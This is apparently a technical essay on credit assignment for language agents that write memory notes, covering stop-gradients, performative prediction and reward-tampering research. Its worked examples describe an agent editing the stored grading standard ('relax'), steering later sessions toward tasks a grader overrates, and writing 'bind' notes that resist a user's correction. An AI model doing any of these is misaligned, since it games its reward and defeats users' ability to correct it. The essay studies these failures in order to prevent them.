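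The agent can still learn to use its notes, because the later session's actions earn R(t+1) with the real note loaded. This helps if the note is "fact". But the cut does not correct the grader's error. The grader still gives 0.9 to a session that loads "steer" and does the easier task, so training teaches the agent to follow such notes when it finds them.

### Memory models that detach their stored states

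Several recent memory models already use a stop-gradient, usually to save computing resources. To compute gradients through earlier steps, a training system has to store the intermediate results of those steps, which take up more space as the sequence gets longer. *Diagonal Equivalence in State Space Models* (2026) notes that this space is bounded only if the carried state is detached, which means putting a stop-gradient on it. *Physical Time as a Missing Dimension of Robot Policy Memory Dynamics* (2026) describes a robot policy that carries its memory from one training segment to the next but cuts the gradient between them to limit how far back the gradient runs.

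*M²AdaptVLA* (2026) describes another robot model in which a later decision can use memory entries from before a boundary, but its gradient cannot reach the operations that wrote them. The model stores its memory as a learned starting value, shared by all demonstrations, plus an increment from the current sequence. The stop-gradient applies only to the increment, so later errors still train the starting value directly. A language agent could have the same gap if its developer detached the notes but used scores from later sessions to tune the memory file that every new agent starts with.

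Detaching can leave the writing untrained. Jeong (2026), in *Trained Persistent Memory for Frozen Encoder–Decoder LLMs*, added six kinds of memory to a frozen language model with 3 billion parameters. Every write ran without gradients to keep the computation from growing over the conversation, so the parameters that control writing stayed at their random starting values and the model learned only to read. With a small memory, three of the six designs recalled almost nothing. With ten times the capacity, all six recalled something, and on average memory closed 8% to 12% of the gap between the answer without it and a perfect answer. A trained reader can therefore get some use out of untrained writing. The experiment used only one random seed. It also had no version with trained writing, so it does not show how much training the writing would have improved the memory.

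*μVLA* (2026) gives a more direct comparison, using a robot policy that carries 64 memory tokens from step to step. Average success on the five training tasks was 48% without memory, 57% with memory but no gradient between steps, and 84% with memory and a gradient through two steps. Nearly all of the gain from adding the gradient came from tasks in which the robot has to remember a colour or a shape. Success rose from 40% to 93% on the colour task, and from 9% to 86% on the task with both shape and colour.

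But letting the gradient run through eight steps also gave only 57%, so carrying credit further back does not reliably help. These robots learn to imitate demonstrations and have no reward to game. The results are therefore evidence about how much a cut can harm useful memory, not about whether it prevents steering.

### A fixed point in place of a maximum

The cut changes the update rule but leaves the measured reward as it was. Training can therefore settle at a point where a different memory would still raise that reward. A constructed example with a single parameter makes this visible. Let the memory be m = 0.5θ + 1 and the later reward be

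r = −(θ − m)² + m

The squared term rewards the later session for matching its behaviour, θ, to the memory. The final term, m, is a bonus for a higher memory value, whatever the session does with it.

With the stop-gradient, m counts as a constant and the gradient is −2(θ − m). This is zero only when θ = m, and putting in m = 0.5θ + 1 gives θ = 2, m = 2 and a reward of 2. For the full gradient, one substitutes for m before differentiating:

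r = −(0.5θ − 1)² + 0.5θ + 1, so dr/dθ = 1.5 − 0.5θ

This is zero at θ = 3, where m = 2.5 and the reward is 2.25. The mismatch of 0.5 between behaviour and memory lowers the reward by 0.25, but the full gradient still leads there because m rises by 0.5 and a higher m is itself rewarded. Without the bonus, both methods would settle at θ = 2.

θ = 2 is a fixed point of the update because it is the best behaviour for the memory it produces. If a developer trained to θ = 3 with the full gradient and then added the stop-gradient, θ would move back to 2 and the reward would fall from 2.25 to 2. Someone watching only the reward curve might think training had failed.

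Training with the stop-gradient also doesn't always settle. If the memory responds more strongly to θ, with m = 1.5θ + 1, the full gradient still finds a maximum at θ = 1, with a reward of 0.25. With the stop-gradient, an agent that starts at θ = 0 raises θ to match the memory, but each increase in θ raises the memory by 1.5 times as much, so θ never catches up and the reward eventually falls without limit.

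### Stable and optimal points

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studies the same distinction for models whose predictions change the data they predict. A model is performatively optimal if no other model has lower loss when each is scored on the data its own predictions produce. It is performatively stable if no other model has lower loss on the data it produces, with that data held fixed.

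They write both using a function of two models, one that produces the data and one whose loss is measured on that data. For agent memory, the first would be the policy that wrote the notes and the second the policy that works in the later session. Ordinary training changes both together. Training with the cut improves the second on notes from the current policy, then has the improved policy write the next notes.

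One example is a coin whose bias depends partly on the model's prediction. A feature X is either +1 or −1, the model gives heads a probability of 1/2 + θX, and the true probability is 1/2 + μX + εθX. The stable model has θ = μ/(1 − ε), and the optimal one has θ = μ/(1 − 2ε).

Suppose μ and ε are both 0.2. When X is +1, the stable model predicts heads with a probability of 75%, which is correct. The optimal model predicts 83.3%, but the true probability is 76.7%. Overstating the probability still lowers the average squared error, from 0.1875 to 0.1833, because a stronger prediction makes the coin more biased and so easier to predict.

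Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated gradient descent, which treats the current data as fixed at each step, converges to a stable point if the loss is smooth and strongly convex (shaped like a bowl) and the data respond weakly enough to the model. Under related conditions, stable and optimal points lie within a distance of each other proportional to the strength of that response. The paper also gives an example with no stable point, in which the outcome is 0 when the prediction is at least 1/2 and 1 when it is lower, so retraining alternates between 1 and 0 forever.

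These guarantees do not carry over well to agent memory, because notes are supposed to change later sessions a lot and the loss of a large neural network is not convex. Even in simpler settings, stable solutions can be far from optimal, as Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) warn in *Outside the Echo Chamber*. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that an optimal point also need not be stable, as with θ = 3 in the one-parameter example.

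### Predictions that stay true once people read them

Treutlein and Hudson, in *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, argue that missing the optimum can be an advantage in an oracle, though it is a defect for a developer who wants low loss. Let p be the probability that the oracle reports and f(p) the true probability once people have read the report. At a fixed point, p = f(p), so the report is still accurate after people act on it. An oracle that maximises its score, taking into account the effect of its report, generally won't report a fixed point, because it can also gain by making the outcome easier to predict.

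Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) analyse the effect of the stop-gradient here in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*. For a score based on squared error, the gradient with f(p) held constant is 2(f(p) − p). It moves the report p towards the true probability f(p) and is zero only when the two are equal. They prove a similar result for a wider class of scoring rules.

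Treutlein and Hudson prefer such an oracle because its reports are accurate and, when several fixed points exist, it does not select among them to serve a goal. They still think an oracle that predicts only what it cannot influence would be safer, since an oracle with a stop-gradient may try to change outcomes to reach a fixed point.

The argument is weaker for notes than for an oracle's reports. An oracle's score depends both on how its report compares with the outcome and on how the report affects the world. The stop-gradient blocks credit for the effect and keeps the comparison, which is enough to teach accuracy. But a text note affects a later session's reward only through the memory, so blocking that path leaves nothing to learn from, unless the note contains a claim that the developer can check separately.

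The oracle result also depends on how the developer computes the gradient. Oesterheld and colleagues note that using policy gradients on the whole score would bring back the performative optimum, for the same reason that credit to a text note has to be cut in the return. So would learning to estimate the score of each possible prediction and then picking the prediction with the highest estimate. Language-agent training could have the same problem if the developer ended the return at the session boundary but added a learned estimate of future reward there, because the note would then get credit for later reward through the estimate. When a score is not differentiable, Oesterheld and colleagues suggest using decoupled approval, in which the overseer judges a separately sampled action, to get the effect of a stop-gradient.

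### Self-confirming notes

Oesterheld and colleagues give an example in which a newspaper's AI predicts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers see the prediction before deciding whether to withdraw their money. The prediction is accurate at three fixed points: 10%, 60% and 90%. In their formula, training with a stop-gradient and small steps leads to 10% from any starting prediction below 60%, and to 90% from any above it. Both predictions are accurate, but a run is much more likely if training ends at 90%.

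An agent's notes can be self-confirming in the same way. Suppose a session has trouble with a test suite and records that the suite is unreliable. The next session skips the tests, finds nothing to contradict the note and copies it forward. Each session acts sensibly given its memory, but the project goes untested. Perdomo and colleagues describe a similar loop in lending, where a bank predicts a high risk of default and so charges more interest, which raises the risk.

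The cut gives the agent no reason to create such a loop, but also no reason to leave it. Ordinary training might break the loop if some note happened to encourage running the tests and sessions that ran them scored better. With the cut, that note gets no credit for the better score. The outcome of training depends on the model's initial habits and on chance.

### Sharing weights between writing and reading

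A language agent normally uses the same weights to write its notes and to do its other work. Updating the weights to improve the other work can therefore change the notes it writes, even though no credit passes through memory.

The one-parameter example shows how large this effect can be. At θ = 0, the memory is 1 and the reward is 0. The stop-gradient updates only move θ closer to the memory, but the memory also depends on θ, so it doubles to 2 by the time training settles. In a language agent, rewarding sessions for doing easier tasks might also make the model more likely to recommend easier tasks in its notes. A change in the notes during training is therefore weak evidence that later reward is reinforcing memory writes despite the stop-gradient.

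A developer could give note-writing its own weights and exclude them from the session's other updates. Note-writing would then change only in response to its own training signal. With credit from later reward cut off, that signal is just the penalty for writing until the developer adds a score for note quality.

### Selecting models on long-run scores

Developers usually train several versions of a model and keep the best. If they compare versions by total reward over long chains of sessions, their choice depends on how memory writes affect later reward, which is the effect the cut removed from the updates. Suppose three runs of the one-parameter example, all trained with no gradient passing through the memory, stop near the fixed point at θ = 1.8, 2.0 and 2.2. Their rewards are 1.89, 2.00 and 2.09, so the developer keeps the third, which has the highest memory.

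Selection can also act on the training method. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that a search that ranks training settings by total episode score would favour methods that optimise the score without a stop-gradient. In the simulations in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, such outer selection loops brought back incentives that the inner training had hidden.

A developer can avoid this by comparing versions on single sessions that all load notes from the same fixed source. Those scores measure how well each version uses notes, but not how well it writes them. Note quality needs a separate measure, because using the long-run score for that would restore the incentive to steer.

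## Theory: judging later sessions by the standards in force when the note was written

In the three-note example, a note can change what the agent does in the next session, but not how the grader scores it. Many memories also store the standards used to judge the work. A user profile may record that the user prefers brief reports, and a project file may define when a task counts as finished. If the agent can write to such a file and a later grader reads it, the agent can raise later reward by changing the standard instead of improving the work.

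Suppose the agent has a fourth option, "relax", which edits the stored definition of a finished task so that code no longer needs tests. The next session does the same work as it would after "blank". The user still wants tests, so the work is worth 0.4, but the grader uses the new definition and scores the work 0.95. After the 0.01 penalty for writing, "relax" scores 0.94, more than the 0.89 for "steer". A more careful grader would not help, because this one already applies the definition correctly.

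Everitt and colleagues analyse this problem in their reward-tampering paper. They distinguish the intended reward function, which captures what the user wants, from the implemented one, which computes the reward. Both the user and the agent can change the implemented function over time. The agent tampers with it if its influence breaks a condition that the user relied on to align the two functions. Banning all memory edits would be too strict, since developers often want the agent to keep a user profile up to date. A "Relax" note and an honest update can be the same kind of edit to the same file.

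### Scoring with the earlier standard

Let S(t) be the state of the world at step t, Θ(t) the reward function in force at that step, and R(S(t); Θ(t)) the reward that this function gives to that state. An ordinary agent that acts at step k, with m as the last step, maximises

R(S(k+1); Θ(k+1)) + R(S(k+2); Θ(k+2)) + … + R(S(m); Θ(m))

Current-reward-function evaluation changes this to

R(S(k+1); Θ(k)) + R(S(k+2); Θ(k)) + … + R(S(m); Θ(k))

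The function at step k, Θ(k), now scores every future state. The agent cannot influence Θ(k), because it is already in place when the agent acts.

Everitt and colleagues trace the idea to Jürgen Schmidhuber's work on self-modifying programs. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program that may rewrite any part of its own code, but only after proving that the rewrite gives higher utility than continuing without it. The proof must use the utility function in force before the rewrite, so the program can replace that function only if the replacement is provably better as measured by the old one.

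For agent memory, the developer would save a copy of the standard just before storing a note, and grade later sessions by that copy when assigning credit to the note. The developer would still credit each later session's own actions under the standard in force during that session. In a chain of ten sessions with a different standard each time, this takes 55 gradings instead of 10, but no sessions need to be rerun.

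| | Blank | Fact | Steer | Relax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True value of the next session | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Score by the standard then in memory, less the penalty | 0.40 | 0.69 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Score by the saved standard, less the penalty | 0.40 | 0.69 | 0.89 | 0.39 |

"Relax" no longer increases reward, and "fact" still scores 0.29 above "blank", so the agent can learn to write useful notes. But "steer" now scores highest, because the grader overrates the easier task under either standard. The design stops notes from affecting reward by changing the standard. They can still affect it by changing later behaviour, whether they give the next session better information or steer it towards the easier task. Everitt and colleagues limit their claim in the same way. They do not count it as tampering when an agent exploits a flaw in a reward function without changing it, and they leave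 open how to specify a good reward function.

### Rocks and diamonds

The reward-tampering paper illustrates the design with a small grid, on which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. At each step, the reward is

Θ_diamond · (number of diamonds in the goal area) + Θ_rock · (number of rocks in the goal area)

Each parameter is either +1 or −1. The user wants diamonds and no rocks, but the parameters start with the opposite values, so the agent initially earns reward for rocks. If the agent steps on the user's tile, the user sets both parameters to their intended values. Two other tiles each flip one parameter when the agent stands on them.

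An ordinary agent sets both parameters to +1 and then collects both rocks and diamonds. With one of each in the goal area, it earns 2 per step, while the intended function would give 0.

An agent that uses current-reward-function evaluation gains nothing from flipping parameters in this way, but its objective still changes whenever its reward function does. It might push rocks into the goal area for several steps and then, after the user corrects the reward function, push them out again to make room for diamonds. Everitt and colleagues call such behaviour time-inconsistent (TI) and describe two ways for an agent to plan when it might occur.

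A TI-considering agent takes later changes to its objective into account. It plans backwards from the last decision, working out the best action there under each reward function that might then be in force. For the decision before that, it treats this later choice as given and finds the best action under the reward function in force at that point, and so on back to the present. On the grid, it predicts that a correction would make it collect diamonds, which its present reward function penalises, so it avoids both the user and the parameter tiles and collects rocks.

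A TI-ignoring agent plans as if its present reward function will govern all its later actions, so it does not need to predict how the function will change, and a correction does not affect the value of its plan. It walks over the user's tile, receives the correction and goes on to collect diamonds.

This good result depends partly on the map. The agent starts directly above the user, with a wall to its right, so the shortest route to the rocks crosses the user's tile. An agent with no incentive to avoid the user also has no incentive to seek the user out, so if the user stood in a far corner, the agent could go on collecting rocks.

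### Notes that bind later sessions

A TI-considering agent keeps a control incentive over its future reward function. Its current action affects the next reward function, which affects its next action, and therefore the resulting state and the reward that the present function assigns to that state. Under three assumptions about the reward function, Everitt and colleagues show that the agent's only reason to influence later functions is to preserve the present one. Schmidhuber's program would also count as TI-considering, because the proof for one rewrite has to cover that rewrite's effects on all later rewrites.

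For memory writes, this incentive would favour notes that bind later sessions to the present standard. Suppose the stored profile wrongly lists brief reports as the user's preference, and the user will correct it to full reports before the next session. A report scores 0.8 if it matches the format listed in the profile and 0.3 if it doesn't. The agent can write nothing, or it can write "bind", an instruction to keep reports brief regardless of later edits to the profile. Writing "bind" carries a penalty of 0.01.

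| How training scores the next session | No note | "Bind" |
|---|---|---|
| Real session, corrected standard | 0.80 | 0.29 |
| Real session, saved standard | 0.30 | 0.79 |
| Rerun with the saved standard in the profile, saved standard | 0.80 | 0.79 |

Ordinary training gives the agent no reason to write "bind", because the session would then produce the wrong kind of report under the corrected standard. Grading the real session by the saved standard gives it one. A developer who only replaces the grader's rubric with an older copy could therefore remove the agent's incentive to edit the standard but give it an incentive to resist the user's corrections.

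The rerun removes both incentives in these examples. It loads the agent's real note but restores the old standard in the profile, so the session follows the same standard the grader applies. This matches the assumption a TI-ignoring agent makes when it plans. Farquhar and colleagues point out that it is also a special case of the path-specific objective, with the reward function as the delicate state and its present value as the substitute. Unlike a rerun that replaces the whole memory, it still gives "fact" credit.

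Whether an agent learns to consider or ignore changes in its objective may depend on the training algorithm. Drawing on earlier analyses, Everitt and colleagues suggest that some variants of SARSA may produce TI-considering agents and that Q-learning may produce TI-ignoring ones. SARSA estimates an action's value using the action the agent actually takes next, whereas Q-learning uses the next action with the highest estimated value. Policy-gradient training on a chain of sessions also uses what actually happened next, which suggests that without the rerun it would lean towards TI-considering behaviour.

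The rerun has a drawback when the agent can foresee a change. If the user has said they will need full reports from next week, a good note would list the data for those reports. But the rerun produces a brief report, so the list receives no reward.

### Three assumptions about the standard

The results about preserving or ignoring later reward functions depend on three assumptions about how those functions interact with the world. A file that the agent, the user and the grader all read can break each of them.

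Both kinds of agent need the assumption that the reward function is private, which means that it can affect the world only through the agent's own actions. Everitt and colleagues give the example of an agent that changes its reward function to convince others that it will cooperate. With a shared memory, the agent could add a strict testing rule to the project file, and the user might then stop checking its work. Later sessions would become easier and could score better even by the saved standard.

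The reward function must also be uninformative, meaning that it does not help predict the next state once the present state and action are known. A user's edits usually do help predict it. For example, if the user adds a rule about French spelling, French documents will probably follow. A TI-considering agent might then gain by deliberately storing a wrong preference, because the user's correction would reveal something useful about later tasks. A TI-ignoring agent does not need this assumption, because it plans as if its later actions will not depend on later versions of the reward function.

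The third assumption is that rewards are state-based, meaning that the score for a later state must not depend on the reward function in force at that time. Saving a copy of the rubric does not guarantee this, because a language model that grades the full transcript will also have the newer rubric in its input if the session loaded it. The saved rubric might also award points for a well-kept user profile, and the agent could then earn reward by changing the profile to suit the rubric. A developer would need to remove the newer rubric from the grader's input and score the upkeep of the profile separately.

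A simpler precaution is to divide the memory into two files. One would hold the grader's standard, which only the user could edit. The other would hold the agent's notes about the user's preferences, which the grader would not read. This would block direct edits such as "relax", but the agent could still influence the standard by influencing the user. Everitt and colleagues do not expect isolating the reward process to work indefinitely as agents become more capable, so they aim to remove the incentive to tamper with it instead.

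### What else the developer has to save

A copy of the rubric's text preserves the standard only if the grader keeps interpreting it the same way. After a model update, the grader might read "adequately tested" more leniently. The reward-tampering paper describes a similar case, in which a reward function takes the agent's internal beliefs as input. One version of the agent might store 90% confidence in the first of two possibilities as (0.9, 0.1), and another might store it as (0.1, 0.9). The same reward function would then favour opposite behaviour, although nothing in the world had changed. The developer should therefore save the grader's weights and prompt along with the rubric.

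The grader also needs evidence of what happened, and some of that evidence may be in memory. A note that falsely records a passed test could mislead the grader under any standard. Everitt and colleagues treat this as a separate problem, tampering with the reward function's input. One remedy they propose is basing the reward on the full history of actions and observations. They show that if a deterministic policy can reliably do the task, some history-based reward function avoids the problem. But their argument uses a function that rewards only that policy, and a developer who could write such a function could usually program the policy directly. In practice, giving the grader the complete log makes a false note easier to detect, but the grader may still miss it.

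### Standards that the agent could not have influenced

Current-reward-function evaluation leaves the user's future corrections out of a note's score. Designers could instead count those corrections, provided that the agent's actions cannot influence which standard the corrections produce.

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies agents that learn their reward function while pursuing it. Such an agent may push the learning in a convenient direction or refuse to learn. It may also choose an action that is worse than some alternative under every relevant reward function. The paper calls a learning process unriggable if the agent cannot steer it towards a reward function that is easier to satisfy, and uninfluenceable if it works by learning facts about the environment. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, and the converse holds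 if the set of possible environments is large enough.

One way to build an uninfluenceable process is direct learning, in which the agent treats the intended reward function as an unknown fact and the user's feedback as evidence about it. By Bayes' rule, a candidate function's probability after the feedback is proportional to its prior probability times the probability of that feedback if the candidate were correct. On the grid, a direct learner that knows it can trust the user visits the user as soon as possible. If there were also an untrustworthy source of corrections, the learner would not update on that source's corrections.

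With direct learning, a stored profile is evidence about what the user wants, so the source of each entry matters. "Relax" would earn nothing extra if the grader knew the agent had written the entry without consulting the user. But someone has to specify how likely each kind of feedback is under each possible intention. The agent cannot learn this from data within the model, because it never observes the intended reward. If the specification is wrong, the agent may dismiss a genuine update as uninformative. A model that treats the user as roughly rational also does not describe feedback the agent has tampered with.

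The other construction scores the agent's real states with a counterfactual reward function, the one that would have arisen if the agent had followed a fixed safe policy. Farquhar and colleagues classify it as a policy baseline, along with decoupled approval. On the grid, the safe policy might be to walk to the user and stay there. An agent that has learned how the user makes corrections can predict that this policy would lead to a reward for diamonds, so it collects diamonds.

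For memory, the safe policy could be a script that asks the user the same neutral question after every session and records the answer word for word. In the reports example, the user would correct the profile under this script too. Writing nothing then scores 0.80 and "bind" scores 0.29, so the agent has no reason to resist the correction. The agent could also earn credit for preparing the data for a full report.

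However, a counterfactual standard can miss real changes in what the user wants. Suppose the user sees a chart in one of the agent's reports and decides that all reports should have charts. If the script would never have produced that chart, the user would not have made the request, so the request doesn't affect the score. The developer also has to estimate what the user would have said. Everitt and colleagues think an agent can learn to estimate this if the user's reasons for making corrections are stable and work the same way in the actual and counterfactual cases. They warn that both constructions can take a lot of computation.

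Both also leave the agent with an incentive to seek information about the reward function. This is often useful, since the agent may ask for clarification, but it could also lead the agent to ask too many questions. For example, a note that makes every later session open with a long list of questions might raise the score while annoying the user.

Everitt and colleagues propose combining the approaches in an agent that learns its reward function by an uninfluenceable process but ignores the possibility that the process will change. If the process began to dismiss good updates, the user could replace it with one that returns the current reward function, and the agent would have no incentive to prevent this. Holtman designs a planner whose reward function people can improve through an input terminal, and suppresses the planner's incentive to manipulate those improvements.

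### A frozen model of the user

A developer could instead train a model to predict the user's judgments, freeze it and use its predictions as the reward. The recommender rewarded for clicks predicted from its users' original opinions works this way. Everitt and colleagues note in *Agent Incentives* that this recommender still has a control incentive over the predicted clicks, which is desirable because it gives the system a reason to show content the user would like.

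For agent memory, the developer could train the model on the user's past ratings and score all later sessions with it, so that editing the profile would not change the standard. This differs from current-reward-function evaluation in how soon an update takes effect. After the user corrects a preference, current-reward-function evaluation applies the correction to every note written from then on, but the frozen model does not apply it unless the developer retrains it. Until then, if the frozen model scores real sessions, it rewards notes like "bind" that keep later sessions to the outdated preference.

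Retraining does not fully solve this. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which an AI system can show conspiracy theories to a user named Bob and turn him into a believer. Bob rates this at −100 before he believes and at +100 afterwards. If each step is scored by Bob's preferences at the time, converting him earns a higher total score once the system plans at least three steps ahead. Scoring by his initial preferences prevents this if he starts as a sceptic. If he starts as a believer, the highest-scoring policy is to keep him one, and to convert him again if he changes his mind. When the developer retrains the model, Bob may endorse the beliefs that the system has maintained. A mistaken profile could persist in the same way if later sessions keep producing work that the user gets used to.

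Fixing the standard also does not stop a system from changing what people want. Carroll and colleagues adapt another example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would dislike the life once he had it. A system that scores everything by his initial ambition encourages him to become a poet and remain one, even though he then rates each step at −10. The change in his preferences is a side effect, so the system has no control incentive over them. Carroll and colleagues define incentives for influence more broadly. Under their definition, an objective creates such an incentive if all its optimal policies lead to different preferences from those that would develop if the system did nothing.

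They also consider scoring by the preferences that would develop without the system, which is close to a counterfactual reward function. This allows for natural changes of mind, but it gives no credit for helping someone improve their preferences beyond what would have happened anyway. If an agent's work taught a user why tests matter, the user's new preference for tests would not count.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find that each one either permits undesirable influence or is too cautious. One of the cautious ones requires a policy to do at least as well as inaction under every preference the person could come to have, which in some of their examples leaves inaction as the only choice. A weaker version for memory would accept a note only if it scores at least as well as "blank" under both the old and new standards. It would reject "relax", which scores 0.39 under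 the old standard against 0.40 for "blank", and accept "fact". It would also accept "steer", because the grader overrates the easier task under both standards.

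## Simulation: substituted state and swapped learners

The case for substituted memory has so far rested on proofs and constructed examples, but researchers have also tested substituted state, and a related method that moves learners between environments, in small simulated worlds. The agents in these worlds don't write notes. But in each world the agent can change something now and benefit from it later, so researchers can test whether a training method gives the agent a reason to make that change.

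### Barging past a person

Farquhar and colleagues built a gridworld in which an agent tries to reach an ice-cream cone before it melts. The long path always reaches the cone, but the ice cream melts on the way and the agent earns a reward of only 1. The short path would earn 10, but a person is standing on it next to a river, and the agent can push them into the water. The person's position is the delicate state.

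| Action | Person on the path | Person in the river |
|---|---|---|
| Take the long path | Reward 1, episode ends | Reward 1, episode ends |
| Take the short path | Nothing happens | Reward 10, episode ends |
| Barge | Person falls in, reward 0 | Nothing happens |

With the ordinary objective, the best policy is to barge, take the short path and earn 10. An agent with the path-specific objective takes the long path and earns 1. Here Farquhar and colleagues used the fixed-state substitute, which scores every plan as if the person stays put. Barging and then taking the short path therefore earns nothing, because the person is still in the way.

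The agent still responds to where the person really is. In a second version, it has a 10% chance of acting at random at each step, so it sometimes barges by accident. When that happens, the person is in the river at the next decision, so the agent takes the short path, which raises its average reward to 1.43. Farquhar and colleagues also calculated a corrected return that subtracts 11 for barging. By that measure, the ordinary agent scores −1, the path-specific agent scores 1, and the version with random errors scores 0.9.

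A memory-writing agent that behaved like this would use any helpful note it found but, as in the three-note example, would not write even good notes to benefit later sessions. The gridworld has no equivalent of "fact", a change the designer wants the agent to make, so it cannot test whether the method teaches useful writing.

Measured reward can be misleading here. The well-behaved agent earns a tenth as much as the other agent. Without the corrected return, a designer could mistake the well-behaved agent for one that had failed to learn, and Farquhar and colleagues assume a real designer would not have that return.

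### A learner that plays against its own past

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike tested whether learners meant to be short-sighted would still give up reward now to make their future data more favourable.

One test adapts the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. The learner plays each round against its own previous action, which it cannot see.

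| | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last round | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last round | 0.5 | 0 |

Cooperating lowers the current reward by 0.5 and raises the next round's reward by 1. Over many rounds, constant cooperation averages 0 and constant defection averages −0.5. But the learner trains with a discount factor of 0, so only the current reward counts, and it passes the test if it mostly defects. Cooperating is like writing a note that takes effort now and raises the next session's reward. A developer who ends every return at the session boundary is relying on the agent to defect, which here means not writing the note.

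In the other test, the learner predicts two random numbers that are each centred on zero, so the best prediction for both is zero. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number is no longer random in the next round and becomes easy to predict. Predicting more than 0.5 adds at least 0.25 to the expected squared error in the current round.

Plain learners passed both tests. *Scheming AIs* tentatively suggests that, for policy gradients, this is because the update favours the better action within a round and does not reinforce whatever led to a good round. But it adds that a learner unable to tell which kind of round it is in will get more reward than expected in a good one, which might strengthen the habit of cooperating that led there.

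This does not happen on average, because the previous action is settled before the learner chooses, and rewards that are already fixed cancel out of the policy gradient. A single update can still move the policy in the wrong direction.

### How selection brought the incentive back

Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel, periodically replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%, and randomly changes settings such as the learning rate. They ranked the learners by their score on the last step before each replacement. With large populations and frequent replacement, learners often failed both tests, even though each learner's updates still used only the current reward.

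One reason is that selection can act over a longer period than the updates do. In an example from *Scheming AIs*, 1,000 agents each play 100 games of StarCraft, and the developer keeps the one that did best in the final game. This would favour an agent that sacrificed earlier games to do better in the last. According to the same report, this kind of outer-loop selection would probably exert much weaker pressure than gradient descent in many cases.

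But learners also cooperated when replacement happened after every step. Krueger and colleagues suggest this is because a learner that cooperates now probably also cooperated on the previous step and is now receiving the benefit. Suppose five learners all cooperate and earn 0. One switches to defecting and earns 0.5, so selection copies it over another learner. On the next step, the copy earns 0.5 because the learner it replaced had cooperated, but the original defector earns −0.5. On the step after that, both defectors earn −0.5 while the cooperators still earn 0, and selection starts to replace the defectors.

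Two further experiments separated these causes. The first isolated the effect of a longer period. An outer policy-gradient loop maximised total reward over the last T steps, and learners cooperated only if T was greater than 1. The second isolated the correlation by using Q-learning with no outer loop. With a discount factor of 0, Q-learning estimates each action's value as the average reward the learner has received for taking it. If a learner that usually cooperates switches to defecting for a while, most of those rounds follow another defection and earn −0.5. The estimate for defecting then falls until the learner switches back to cooperating.

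In 10 of 30 runs, the Q-learner cooperated most of the time, and this persisted when the researchers extended runs from 3,000 steps to 50,000. To get this result, they had to give each learner an artificial record of a bad result from defecting and set the starting state to "cooperate". Without this setup, the learner always defected. The experiment therefore shows that a short-sighted method can fail, but not how often it would fail in ordinary use.

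Because of the correlation, even single-session scores can lead a developer to pick an agent that writes bad memory notes. Suppose a developer compares two versions of an agent on one session each, and each version loads notes it wrote earlier. In the three-note example, the version that always writes "steer" scores 0.89 and the one that always writes "fact" scores 0.69. The developer would pick the "steer" version, although neither score includes anything that happened after the session.

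### Rotating learners through environments

Krueger and colleagues propose a remedy called context swapping, which places N learners in N copies of the environment and moves every learner to the next copy after each step. At step t, learner i is in copy (i + t) mod N. A learner that cooperates still loses 0.5, but the benefit of 1 goes to the next learner to arrive in that copy, which is a competitor in the selection step.

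Swapping reduced failures in both tests to nearly the level of plain learners, and no Q-learner cooperated most of the time. The main exception was small populations with frequent replacement. With ten learners and replacement after every step, the learners still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

To apply this to memory, a developer would train several agents and have each session load a note that a different agent wrote. Writing "steer" would then lower the writer's score by 0.01 and raise the reader's by 0.50. The writer would gain nothing from writing either "steer" or "fact", just as when credit stops at the memory boundary.

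Training could even slightly discourage useful notes, because some methods subtract the group's average score from each agent's score. In a group of eight, a note that raises its reader's score by 0.30 raises the average by about 0.04, which lowers the writer's relative score by the same amount.

### When the reader is a copy of the writer

Developers usually train a language model as one set of weights that runs many sessions in parallel. If the developer swaps notes between those sessions, the model still reads notes written by a copy of itself. Whether this restores the incentive depends on how the developer uses the scores.

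If the return for each note includes only the writer's own sessions, and no agent gets its own note back, shared weights do not matter, because the words the model happened to sample for a note cannot affect the rewards in that note's return. But if the developer adds the rewards of all the parallel sessions and credits the total to every note, the writer's return again includes the reader's reward.

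Shared weights also matter if the developer trains several versions of the model and keeps the best. If notes circulate only among copies of the same version, a version that writes "steer" also reads "steer", and it outscores one that writes facts.

Biologists describe the same effect with Hamilton's rule. A behaviour spreads if r · b is greater than c, where c is what the individual loses, b is what another gains, and r is their relatedness. In the prisoner's dilemma test, c is 0.5 and b is 1. If r is the chance that a learner follows a copy of itself, and its predecessor is otherwise drawn at random from the population, selection favours cooperation when r is above 0.5. The threshold is much lower for notes. Writing "steer" lowers the writer's reward by 0.01 and raises its reader's by 0.50, so selection would favour it at any r above 0.02.

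In *A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism*, Waibel, Floreano and Keller (2011) tested the rule on simulated robots that pushed food items to a wall. Each robot could keep the reward for an item or share it among the seven others in its group. Selection acted on individual scores for 500 generations. Across five levels of relatedness (r) and five cost-to-benefit ratios (c/b), sharing became common whenever r was greater than c/b. At a c/b of 0.01, close to that of "steer", robots shared nearly everything when r was about 0.25 and almost nothing when they were unrelated.

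Ten pairs of simulations in *Evolutionary robotics simulations help explain why reciprocity is rare in nature* gave a similar result. Robots rarely helped random partners, but often helped when their partner was always a clone. A Q-learner that plays against itself can also move from constant defection to a cooperative policy, according to *Self-Play Q-learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2023). However, those learners gave weight to later rewards, so they were not short-sighted.

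Selection on group scores can undo the effect of swapping learners, even if all the learners have different weights. Waibel, Keller and Floreano (2009), in *Genetic Team Composition and Level of Selection in the Evolution of Cooperation*, treat team composition and the level of selection as separate choices, and find that the best combination depends on how much cooperation a task needs. A developer who keeps the group of agents with the highest total score is selecting at the team level, so a note's full effect on its reader's score counts towards whether the group is kept.

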